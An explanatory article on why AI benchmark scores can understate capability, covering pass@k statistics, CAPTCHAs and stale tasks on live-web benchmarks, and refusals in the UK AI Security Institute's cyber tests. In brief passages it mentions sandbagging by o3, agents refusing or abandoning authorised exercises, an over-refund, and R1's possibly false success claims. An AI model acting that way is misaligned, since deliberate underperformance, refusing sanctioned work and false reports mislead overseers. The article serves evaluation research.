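# How benchmarks can underestimate AI capabilities: incidental failures and the cost of best-case testing

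## What a benchmark score measures, and how it can fall below capability

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems, and policymakers and investors read the scores as evidence of what the systems can do. But a score can overstate or understate a system's ability. A system may score well because its training data contained the answers, or because it found a trick that satisfies the marking program. It may score badly because a website blocks visitors who can't prove they are human, a server runs out of memory, or a marking program rejects a correct answer over its format. These are incidental failures, which are failed attempts caused by something other than a lack of the skill being tested. Enough of them will give a capable system a low score.

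### From a task to a pass rate

Many current benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, to reach a goal. A language model alone only produces text, so programmers wrap it in a scaffold: the prompts, tools, memory and loop that let it act. (ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks, calls the scaffold a harness.) *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. The benchmark runs on evaluation infrastructure, which includes the machines, containers, network, logging and grading code. A container is a sealed-off software environment that holds one attempt.

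Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a run into inputs, execution and outputs. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the inputs are the bug report, the scaffold's description of the available tools, and any standing instructions the model's provider adds. Execution is a loop. For example, the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold returns the contents or an error, and the model uses that reply to write its next message. The loop may repeat a few times or thousands of times, until the agent declares the work finished or reaches a limit on steps, time, cost or text. The limit on text is called the token budget, and it caps how many tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write in one attempt. Whatever the agent has produced by then goes to the grader, which may compare the answer with a stored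 one, run software tests, or have another language model judge it.

The transcript of an attempt is its full log, including instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Most agent benchmarks score only the outcome and report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate under one fixed set-up is the average-case score.

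An attempt that ends without a pass usually counts against the agent, whatever the reason. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) states that failed or incomplete trials stay in the denominator. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, also counts model connection errors and other system errors as unsuccessful trials.

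An experiment for Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows how much the convention for scoring errors matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, sent the same science questions to the same open models through different hosting companies. Its staff retried each question up to three times, then marked any remaining error as a wrong answer. Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, and some cut replies short. The rate-limit errors alone lowered the affected hosts' scores substantially. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI instead makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in pathological cases. The same model can therefore get two different scores, depending on how errors are handled. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the underlying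 limitation that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why.

### One attempt and many

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. Then:

- pass@1 = p, the chance that one attempt succeeds;
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds;
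- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. Pass@k suits work in which a good check, such as a software test, can pick the right answer out of many. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, added pass^k for work in which the agent has to be right every time. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of passing all three of three attempts (pass^3) and about a 98% chance of passing at least one (pass@3).

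Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators estimate it. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the unbiased estimates are:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction in the pass@k estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k consistently underestimates pass@k. With two successes in ten attempts, this substitution gives a pass@5 of 67%, while the unbiased formula gives 78%.

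Agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose agents A and B both have a pass@1 of 50%. A solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, while B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With ten attempts per task, A's pass@10 (the share of tasks solved at least once) is still 50%, while B's is 99.9%. Their pass^10 (the share solved every time) is 50% for A and 0.1% for B. A company deploying an agent to customers would prefer A, but B is more informative for anyone who wants to know which tasks an agent can solve at all. Pass@1 scores alone would not distinguish the two. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

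*Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. The upper bound holds only for the set-up tested. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the present system and does not predict or bound what further training would achieve. Zero observed successes also do not prove that the true success rate is zero, since an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

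Repeated attempts also correct only for bad luck. If the container lacks a software package that the task requires, every attempt fails, and pass@100 is zero even for an agent that would succeed with the package installed. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many trials with a frontier model most often means that the task is broken, not that the agent is incapable. Best-case performance is therefore broader than pass@k. It is what a system achieves at least once when it has ample resources and help past incidental obstacles. Evaluators call the work of reaching this performance elicitation, which includes better prompts, tools and scaffolds as well as larger budgets and repeated attempts.

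### Why scores err in both directions

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what AI systems can do. Scores can overstate capability, they argue, because automatic grading requires a precisely specified task, and developers can optimise a model for any task specified that precisely. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, increasingly uses exercises that resemble benchmark tasks, and some evaluation platforms are also used for training. Test questions also leak into training data, directly or in close paraphrase. Sandboxed tasks leave out much of the mess of real work, such as vague instructions and situations that nobody planned for.

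Kapoor and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can understate what agents can do. First, long attempts with generous resources are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times (about $20,000 for a C compiler that Claude agents wrote, and about $1,000 for an iPhone app), so benchmark designers settle for simpler tasks and smaller budgets. Second, large samples are used to estimate average performance, whereas the frontier of what agents can do is defined by their best performance. Third, agents can be stopped by obstacles that a person could clear in a moment, such as a policy refusal, a crashed server, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). Clearing these by hand is practical in one long experiment, but not across hundreds of tasks every time someone runs a benchmark.

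Kapoor and colleagues care about the best case because what an agent can do today only at high cost and under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common, and an early demonstration gives institutions time to prepare. They recommend open-world evaluations, in which evaluators give an agent a long task in a real or realistic setting, run it once or a few times, allow human help, and read the transcripts closely. They concede that such experiments are hard to reproduce and cannot rank models cleanly. A single success may also be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, so they advise evaluators to report, where feasible, the success rate per dollar or a pass@k with large k alongside it.

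Part of this argument is about how readers interpret scores. An average of 54% can be correct as an average, but it underestimates capability if someone reads it as the most the model can achieve. The argument also shows only that a gap between score and capability can exist. The size of the gap has to be measured, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same on a web-browsing benchmark as on a programming one.

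Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that designers should build better benchmarks, but they doubt this will solve the problem in practice, because even careful evaluators cannot foresee everything that agents will do on long tasks. Kapoor and colleagues add that correcting a benchmark prevents people from using it to compare this year's models with last year's unless somebody reruns all the old models.

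### A catalogue of threats

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent transcripts, compared their findings with published reports from evaluation organisations, and sorted the problems by the inference each one undermines. Threats to internal validity undermine the inference from score to ability, while threats to external validity undermine the inference from ability on the test to usefulness outside it. A separate group concerns safety, since an agent may pass a task but do something harmful on the way, such as refunding a customer more than double the correct amount.

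Cheating and shortcuts, which inflate scores, are threats to internal validity. Some threats to each kind of validity can make an agent look weaker than it is.

| Threat | Type of validity | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental barriers | Internal | Tools or packages are missing or faulty | Researchers raised a cybersecurity score by 10% by installing missing Python packages |
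| Grading artifacts | Internal | The grader rejects sound work | Overly strict numerical ranges on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Refusals counted as failures | Internal | The model declines outright (a hard refusal) or stops working without an outright refusal (a soft refusal) | Cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Sandbagging | Internal | The model underperforms on purpose | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty |
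| Scaffold limitations | External | The scaffold suits the model badly | A change of scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark by up to 11%, according to Epoch AI |
| Resource constraints | External | A timeout or budget ends the attempt | Small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy |
| Persistent failure modes | External | One obstacle blocks many different tasks | CAPTCHAs and pop-ups on web-navigation benchmarks |

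Whether a problem is one of internal or external validity depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues use the token budget as an example. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a tight budget that stops the agent early undermines the measurement itself. If it is meant to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score is accurate, and the only doubt is whether it applies to other conditions.

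CAPTCHAs raise the same difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues use them as a standard example of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, while Kirgis and colleagues (many of the same people) list them among the failures that may continue to limit agents in real use. Both can be right, because an agent that can plan a trip but can't get past the airline's CAPTCHA has the planning skill but still can't buy the ticket. Whether a failure is incidental depends on which skill the evaluator wants to measure, so the evaluator has to name that skill first.

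### Two illustrations of what faults cost

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of scale. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose an agent can do 60% of the tasks in a benchmark, and an independent fault, such as a crashed container, ruins 10% of attempts. The expected score is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%. The loss is six points rather than ten because some of the faults affect attempts that would have failed anyway. An evaluator who knows the fault rate can divide 54 by 0.9 to recover 60, but only if faults occur at random. The score would be 50% if every fault fell on a task the agent could do, and 60% if every fault fell on a task it couldn't.

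Now suppose the risk arises at every step. An agent with a 0.5% chance of a fatal fault at each step has a 0.995^200, or about 37%, chance of completing 200 steps without one. The chance is about 90% over 20 steps and below 1% over 1,000. If the agent could otherwise do 60% of tasks at each length, it would score about 54% on the 20-step tasks and 22% on the 200-step tasks. On a chart of score against task length, this constant fault rate would look very much like a limit on how long the agent can sustain its work.

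Retries would recover much of the loss. Five attempts at the 200-step length give about a 90% chance of at least one run without a fault, at up to five times the cost. The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect, because many faults are not fatal, and an agent that receives an error message can often try another route. But the same formula also describes an agent that makes a fatal mistake of its own once in 200 steps on average, so an evaluator cannot tell from the falling curve alone whether the infrastructure or the agent caused the failures.

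### Telling a fault from a limit

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work autonomously, published its *Autonomy evals guide* in 2024 with the aim of correcting easily fixable failures during testing. METR called a failure spurious if modest further elicitation would remove it, and real if there was no obvious fix. A bug that cuts off the task instructions was spurious, and so was an ethical refusal, because a small amount of further training would probably remove it. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept counted as a real failure. METR also recognised that some failures involve trade-offs. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully can run out of tokens on one task, but the same habit may help on another.

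Evaluators could fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, fix it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They were to make an honest effort to overcome real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, then count any that remained on the test itself as failures. The concern was that an obstacle that stopped the evaluator might not stop others for long, since someone who stole a model could retrain it and a large population of users might find better prompts. METR offered these categories of failure as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

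These methods are vulnerable to errors in classifying failures. METR warned that the method may underestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators misclassify failures or if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, and may overestimate them if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. An evaluator who is free to call any failure spurious can raise a score by almost any amount.

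Removing a suspected obstacle and rerunning the benchmark with the same model, tasks and standard of success is more informative than labelling the failure. If the score rises, the first score understated the model's capability by at least that much, and perhaps more, since other obstacles may remain. If the score doesn't rise, either the model lacks the skill or something else is preventing it from succeeding.

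The repair must not do any of the agent's work. Restarting a crashed server leaves the task as hard as it was, but a hint about where the bug is makes it easier. The rise in score must also be larger than chance would produce. When Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, under various prompts and sampling settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. On a test of that size, a three-point rise after a repair could be due to chance.

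## CAPTCHAs and other barriers on the live web

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A site owner puts a CAPTCHA puzzle in front of a page that bots might abuse, such as a login form or a checkout, and the server withholds the page until the visitor solves it. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes an arms race in which site owners began with distorted text, switched to grids of photographs once software could read the text, and then moved to small games that require spatial reasoning.

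A single CAPTCHA can make an agent fail a whole task. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest of three hotels. The agent finds two prices, but the third hotel's site shows a CAPTCHA, so the agent can't name the cheapest. A grader that checks only the answer gives it zero, the same score as an agent that can't compare prices at all. Yaxin Luo, a doctoral student at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), had this problem while building a shopping agent. In MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025), Luo recalls that the agent could reason through complicated requests but got stuck at login or checkout, where it kept refreshing the page, failing the puzzle and trying again.

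Other barriers have the same effect. A server with a rate limit rejects requests from an address that has sent too many. A cookie notice covers the page until the visitor closes it. A redesigned site may no longer have the feature that a task depends on. A page's content can also depend on the visitor's location. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the home page of the sports site ESPN may show or hide whole sports for this reason.

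### How often barriers stop an agent

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on live websites using tasks that ordinary people submitted, such as finding the last train of the day from Cardiff to Barry Docks. For each task, the platform ran two of five models, chosen at random, with the same scaffold (an open-source library called BrowserUse). The person who had submitted the task watched a replay of each attempt and voted for one agent or a tie. Anupam and colleagues kept 109 of these comparisons and used the votes to rank the models. DeepSeek R1 came first, although it was the only one of the five that couldn't see screenshots. The ranking is rough, because each pair of models received only about eleven votes.

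The voters also marked each of the agents' steps as correct or incorrect, given the agent's stated goal for that step, and explained what had gone wrong. Language models then sorted 218 pieces of this feedback into recurring problems. Fifteen pieces (6.9%) concerned CAPTCHAs or similar checks, and twelve (5.5%) concerned cookie notices that the agent failed to handle. A second sorting tool found 29 cases of blocked access, a broader group that includes rate limits. Repeated parsing errors were far more common and made up about a quarter of the feedback.

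These figures are counts of complaints about steps, so we can't tell from them how many of the 109 votes were decided by a blocked page. Votes are also less sensitive to barriers than pass rates are. If both agents run into the same CAPTCHA, a voter can still prefer the one that got further, but both attempts would count as failures in a pass rate.

To study pop-ups more closely, Anupam and colleagues wrote 80 tasks for the BBC's website, which reliably showed their agents a privacy banner. One of the five models, o4-mini, read all the transcripts and judged what had happened.

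| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, when noticed | Claimed to have finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.8% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | – | 53.8% |

The models that could see the banner rarely got rid of it. R1 never noticed it and claimed success most often, and Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 misleads its users. That may be too harsh, because some of R1's claims may have been true. The experiment recorded claims of success without checking them, and R1 worked from a list of the page's elements, which may still have included the text under the banner.

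### Open CaptchaWorld

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Open CaptchaWorld*, a benchmark made up of CAPTCHAs. Commercial CAPTCHAs are proprietary, so the team designed 225 puzzles of their own in 20 types, including matching images, counting objects, sliding a piece into place and clicking icons in a given order. They left out distorted text and plain image classification because simple programs can already solve those.

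People solved 93.3% of the CAPTCHA puzzles, while the best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%, and one running on the older o1 solved 5%. All nine models could pick out an animal, but none could complete the sliding puzzle. Each agent tried each type of puzzle only once, so one puzzle is worth about five percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

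The transcripts suggest that some of these failures came from a weakness that would also matter in ordinary tasks. In several puzzles, o3 described the right goal but clicked in the wrong place or couldn't line up a piece precisely. An agent with that weakness would presumably struggle with a price slider too. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) found something similar in ordinary tasks on simulated websites, where dragging was the weakest skill for all ten open models tested. None completed more than 24% of the drags and gestures.

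Luo and colleagues criticize benchmark designers for filtering out pages with CAPTCHAs, naming AgentBench and VisualWebArena. They argue that CAPTCHAs protect the sites where people do much of their everyday business, such as shops and ticket sellers, so leaving them out makes agents look more capable than they are. Kapoor and colleagues worry about the opposite error, where a benchmark counts blocked attempts as failures and so understates what the agent can do. The two concerns are compatible because they involve different ways of running a test and different uses of the score.

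The scores from 2025 are already out of date. Only two of the nine models had solved Bingo puzzles, in which the visitor completes a line in a grid, but Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solve 80–90% of them on the first attempt. The group responded with 27 new types of puzzle designed to keep agents out. People solve nearly all of these, while agents solved fewer than 10%. An agent's chance of getting past a CAPTCHA therefore depends on the age of the puzzle as well as on the model.

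### What evaluators do with blocked pages

Protected sites are hard to keep out of a live-web benchmark. WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, was meant to avoid CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues note that this is increasingly difficult to guarantee. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 sites that also excluded sites with strong bot protection. By October 2026, when Pham-Dinh and colleagues reported running agents on both benchmarks, some of the remaining sites had begun to block their browser.

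In two full runs of WebVoyager, 93% of the attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site. On Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded every site where at least half of the attempts ended with a reported bot check, which removed nine sites and their 20 tasks. They never tried to get past a check, and they chose what to remove without looking at which tasks an agent had solved.

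They ran one agent on the full benchmarks and recalculated its scores without the removed tasks:

- On WebVoyager, its score rose from 60.3% on 643 tasks to 69.2% on 536.
- On Online-Mind2Web, its score rose from 25.7% on 300 tasks to 26.1% on 280.

Bot checks explain only part of the nine-point rise on WebVoyager. Of the 107 removed tasks, 43 were on Cambridge Dictionary, and the other 64 were impossible or out of date. The agent can have solved very few of the dictionary tasks, so removing them alone would have raised its score by about four points. The blocked sites held about 6.7% of the tasks in each benchmark, so even a perfect agent would have lost no more than about seven points to them on this network. A weaker agent loses fewer points because it would have failed more of the blocked tasks anyway, which helps explain why the score on Online-Mind2Web hardly moved.

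Many of an agent's failures on live sites can have causes unrelated to its ability. *WebFovea* (2026), which presents a screenshot-based agent, sorts 100 tasks on live sites by the agent's best result over several runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly. Its network could not reach the site in 16 tasks, the stored answer was outdated or used a different definition in 13, and the agent met structural obstacles, including an image CAPTCHA, in six. Only about seven failures were clearly the agent's own. However, the agent's developers sorted the results themselves, and they had a reason to attribute failures to other causes.

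These counts may miss some barriers. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a scan of 100,000 popular sites in which 14% of front pages detected a common research crawler. A site that detects a bot doesn't always block it, and may instead serve it different content. The transcript would then show an agent reading what looks like an ordinary page and giving a wrong answer.

### How quickly tasks go stale

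A benchmark on the live web starts to decay as soon as its designers publish it. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports that 96 of 780 tasks (12%) from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, had expired, even though the sample excluded tasks with time-sensitive wording. A year later, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. The rise from 12% to 47% overstates the speed of decay, because the second check included time-sensitive tasks and also counted tasks whose recorded route through a site no longer worked.

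Dates are the most predictable problem. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, which nobody can book once the date has passed. Evaluators usually move the dates forward, but Akkil and colleagues found that many don't explain how. The new date affects the difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it. Other tasks can't be fixed by changing the date. *RMSWeb* (2026) drops 55 of the 643 tasks for that reason and keeps 588, while Pham-Dinh and colleagues keep 536. Two scores on "WebVoyager" may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

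Stale tasks lower every agent's score, but a benchmark can also have faults that raise scores. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. OpenAI had reported that its web agent, Operator, scored 87% on WebVoyager. When Akkil and colleagues updated the dates, clarified the instructions, replaced easy tasks and required agents to use the site named in the task, Operator scored 68.6%. Repairing the benchmark lowered the score, so a known barrier doesn't by itself show that the published figure was too low.

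### When an obstacle belongs to the task

A CAPTCHA is incidental when a benchmark tests whether an agent can plan a purchase, but not when it tests whether the agent can buy something unaided on today's web. Even in the second case, a CAPTCHA is incidental if it appears only because of how the test is run. A benchmark that sends hundreds of attempts from one network looks much more like a bot attack than one shopper's agent does, so it may face barriers that a customer would not. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that bot checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address, so on Online-Mind2Web they waited two minutes between attempts on the same site. Anupam and colleagues also warn that the failures they found may be specific to their system.

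Pop-ups are different because the site owner expects visitors to close them and continue. An agent that sees a cookie notice and can't dismiss it lacks a basic browsing skill, unless its scaffold gives it no way to click the button. Failing a stale task shouldn't count against the agent under either question, since a person would fail it too.

CAPTCHAs are a further complication because they exist to keep software out. Liu and colleagues regard a puzzle that agents pass half the time as a critical security failure. Whether an agent can buy something unaided therefore depends partly on whether the shop allows it. If shops decided to admit shopping agents, the agents' success rate would rise at once, even if the models did not improve.

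### What each remedy stops measuring

Excluding blocked pages is the easiest remedy, and it suits questions about navigation. But Luo and colleagues believe the excluded sites tend to be more commercial and popular. If so, they aren't a random sample. Designers also exclude some actions for safety. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers 108 live sites, leaves out real purchases, private accounts and sending emails, so a high score on it would not show that an agent can complete an order, even on a site without a CAPTCHA.

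*Mind2Web 2* (2025) mostly avoids tying tasks to a particular site, so an agent can look elsewhere when a source has changed or disappeared. Akkil and colleagues instead fail an agent that leaves the named site, because companies often restrict which sites their tools may use. Letting agents choose their sources keeps a benchmark usable for longer, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether an agent can cope with a given website.

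A person can also clear the barrier and hand the page back to the agent, as the rules of the iPhone-app experiment allowed. This keeps the real site in the test, but the test no longer measures whether the agent could have finished alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such help makes it harder to separate what the agent achieved from what the human did, and they ask evaluators to document every intervention.

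Simulated websites run on the evaluator's own server, so outside bot checks and redesigns can't interfere. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues for them partly because anti-bot measures are likely to become stricter. Akkil and colleagues object that such sites have a narrow range of designs and interactions. Skills learned on simulated sites do seem to carry over to live ones to some extent. After Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model on simulated sites and added a planner, its success on the live WebVoyager tasks rose by 20 points.

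Evaluators can measure how much barriers lower an agent's success rate by deliberately putting them back. *WAREX* simulates common website failures while an existing benchmark runs, and it significantly lowered success rates on all three benchmarks tested. Because the agent and the tasks stay the same, the drops can be attributed to the simulated failures.

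## Refusals scored as failures in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

An agent can fail a task by refusing to do it, as well as by being blocked by an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. Most graders record a refusal as an ordinary failure. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous skills such as hacking.

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of its own test transcripts. The transcripts contained hard refusals, where the agent declines outright, and soft refusals, where it stops working, for example by saying the task is impossible or asking the user to take over.

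### Nine models and 71 security exercises

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The Institute gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 exercises, or 710 attempts per model and 6,390 in total. The exercises ranged from novice to expert level. Two developers had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. The study calls the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with higher numbers for newer models.

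Each agent worked on a Linux virtual machine with five tools: a command line, Python, two programs for analysing compiled software, and a tool for submitting the flag. The scaffold used ReAct, a common version of the loop of messages and tool calls. If a message contained no tool call, the scaffold prompted the agent to continue. An attempt ended only when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window (the text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of wrong flags.

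Under these rules, an agent that refused a task could not end the attempt. The scaffold would keep prompting the agent until it reached the text limit, and the attempt would then count as a failure.

In the headline results, the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

### How transcript length exposed the refusals

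Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, so nobody could read them all. Staff at the Institute first read a sample of failed attempts from ten exercises and noticed refusals by B4 and B5. They then used simple measurements to find out how common the refusals were.

The first measurement was the number of messages in each transcript, and most had between 100 and 800. Transcripts with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes, since a correct flag ends the attempt. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal into the submission tool, as if it were a flag. The scaffold marked it incorrect, and B4 produced another refusal. Over its 710 attempts, B4 called the submission tool about 60,000 times, or about 85 times per attempt.

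The mix of message types supported the same conclusion. When an agent follows the scaffold's instructions, about half the messages are its own and half are tool outputs, with hardly any user prompts. The transcripts of B1, B2 and B3 contained many prompts to continue, because these models often wrote messages without calling a tool. B4's transcripts contained many notices that a submission was incorrect. These extra messages used up tokens and may have made it harder for the agents to keep track of their work.

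No single measurement would have caught every problem. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, which was a warning sign. B4 called one in nearly all of its messages, but only because it was refusing through the submission tool. An evaluator who looked only at the rate of tool calls would have thought that B4 was working normally.

The Institute also searched a subset of the transcripts for set phrases. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. Usage-policy flags, which are warnings from the developer that a request may break its rules, appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The presence of a flag doesn't prove that it caused B5 to fail the attempt. B5 was one of the two models that solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

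### Agents that gave up

A1, B2 and B3 usually started work but later stopped making progress. They declared the task impossible, asked for help, told the user what to do next, or summarised what they had done and made no further tool calls. A1 began one message with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration", then explained that it could not continue without access to certain program files.

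To measure this behaviour, the Institute had another language model, GPT-4.1, read the agents' messages one at a time and mark any that matched a given statement. On ten exercises that the agents had failed, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task could not be solved, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. Message length was another sign of the behaviour, as the median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. A1, B2 and B3 wrote long messages more often as an attempt went on, and tended to do so where they had stopped making tool calls.

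Soft refusals are harder to interpret than hard ones. METR's guide classed ethical refusals as spurious failures, but an agent that gives up may not belong in that category. It may have the skill but lack persistence, in which case a better prompt might keep it working. It may also have run out of ideas, which is a real limit on its ability. A1 may have failed to find the files, or they may have been missing. The Institute had already told the agents to be tenacious and to work without help from a user, so that prompt, at least, was not enough to prevent soft refusals.

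### Whether newer models refuse less

Policy flags in 31% of B5's transcripts suggest that the problem was not disappearing, even though A4 and B5, the newest models, almost never triggered GPT-4.1's checks for refusals.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. The phrase search counted every transcript that contained a phrase. The Institute reported GPT-4.1's findings as a share of the messages in a transcript, so a single refusal among several hundred messages would barely raise the rate. GPT-4.1's results also came from only ten unsolved and ten solved exercises. GPT-4.1 was given only the text that an agent wrote alongside its tool calls. B5 wrote no such text more than 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was instructed to mark an empty message as containing no refusal. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that B5 seldom refused.

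Cost is one reason to check only a sample. It cost about £30 to check ten failed attempts by each of the nine models for a single statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, or less if many of them are short.

The study's larger gap is that the Institute did not remove the refusals and rerun the exercises. It thought B4 might have scored much higher, but could not say whether B4 or any other model would have solved more exercises, or which problems the models would have solved with a different prompt, scaffold or jailbreak (an input designed to get around a model's safety training).

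### How much success the refusals could hide

Even without a second run, simple arithmetic puts limits on the hidden success. Let s be the share of attempts that succeeded and r the share that the agent refused. Let q be the share of the refused attempts that would have succeeded if the agent had tried. Its success rate without refusals would then be:

t = s + r × q

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the success rate without refusals lies between s and s + r, assuming that whatever removes the refusals leaves the other attempts unchanged. For example, an agent that refuses 30% of attempts and succeeds in 35% (an invented figure) would succeed in between 35% and 65% without refusals. B4 refused at least 30% of attempts, so its upper limit could be more than 30 points above its observed success rate.

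Excluding the refused attempts means dividing 35% by 0.7, which gives a success rate of 50%. As with crashed containers, this is accurate only if the refused attempts were no harder or easier than the others. The agent's true rate would be 41% if they were harder and it would have succeeded in only 20% of them, or 59% if they were easier and it would have succeeded in 80%.

B4 may have refused harder exercises more often. The Institute plotted one attempt by each model at ten exercises that none of the nine models had solved, and on seven of them B4 hardly used the command line or Python. The Institute thought it plausible that B4 was calling the submission tool instead. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of refusal, there would be only about a 1% chance of seven or more refusals in ten. This is far from proof, because ten attempts are a small sample and 30% is a minimum, but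 it suggests that dividing by 0.7 would overestimate B4's ability.

### Scattered and concentrated refusals

The Institute's main score was pass@10, and how much refusals lower it depends on how they are spread across the exercises. A 30 per cent refusal rate over 710 attempts is 213 refusals, which could be three on every exercise or ten out of ten on about 21 exercises.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving any exercise when it tries:

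| Refusals | Average success rate | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.9% |
| 30% of attempts, at random on every exercise | 35% | 98.7% |
| Every attempt on 30% of exercises | 35% | 69.9% |

When refusals are scattered across exercises, the agent still makes about seven real attempts at each one, and one success is enough. When it refuses every attempt at an exercise, more attempts don't help. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but counting refusals separately for each exercise would distinguish them.

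Repeated attempts compensate less for random refusals on difficult exercises. If the agent has only a 10% chance of success when it tries, these refusals lower pass@10 from 65% to 52%.

The limit of s + r also applies only to the average over attempts. Pass@10 requires just one success per exercise. The 213 refusals could have included three on each of the 71 exercises, and any of those attempts might have succeeded without the refusal. In the worst case, then, refusals could account for every exercise the agent failed to solve.

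### Finding refusals and running the attempts again

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use the example of an evaluation that produced unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals differently.

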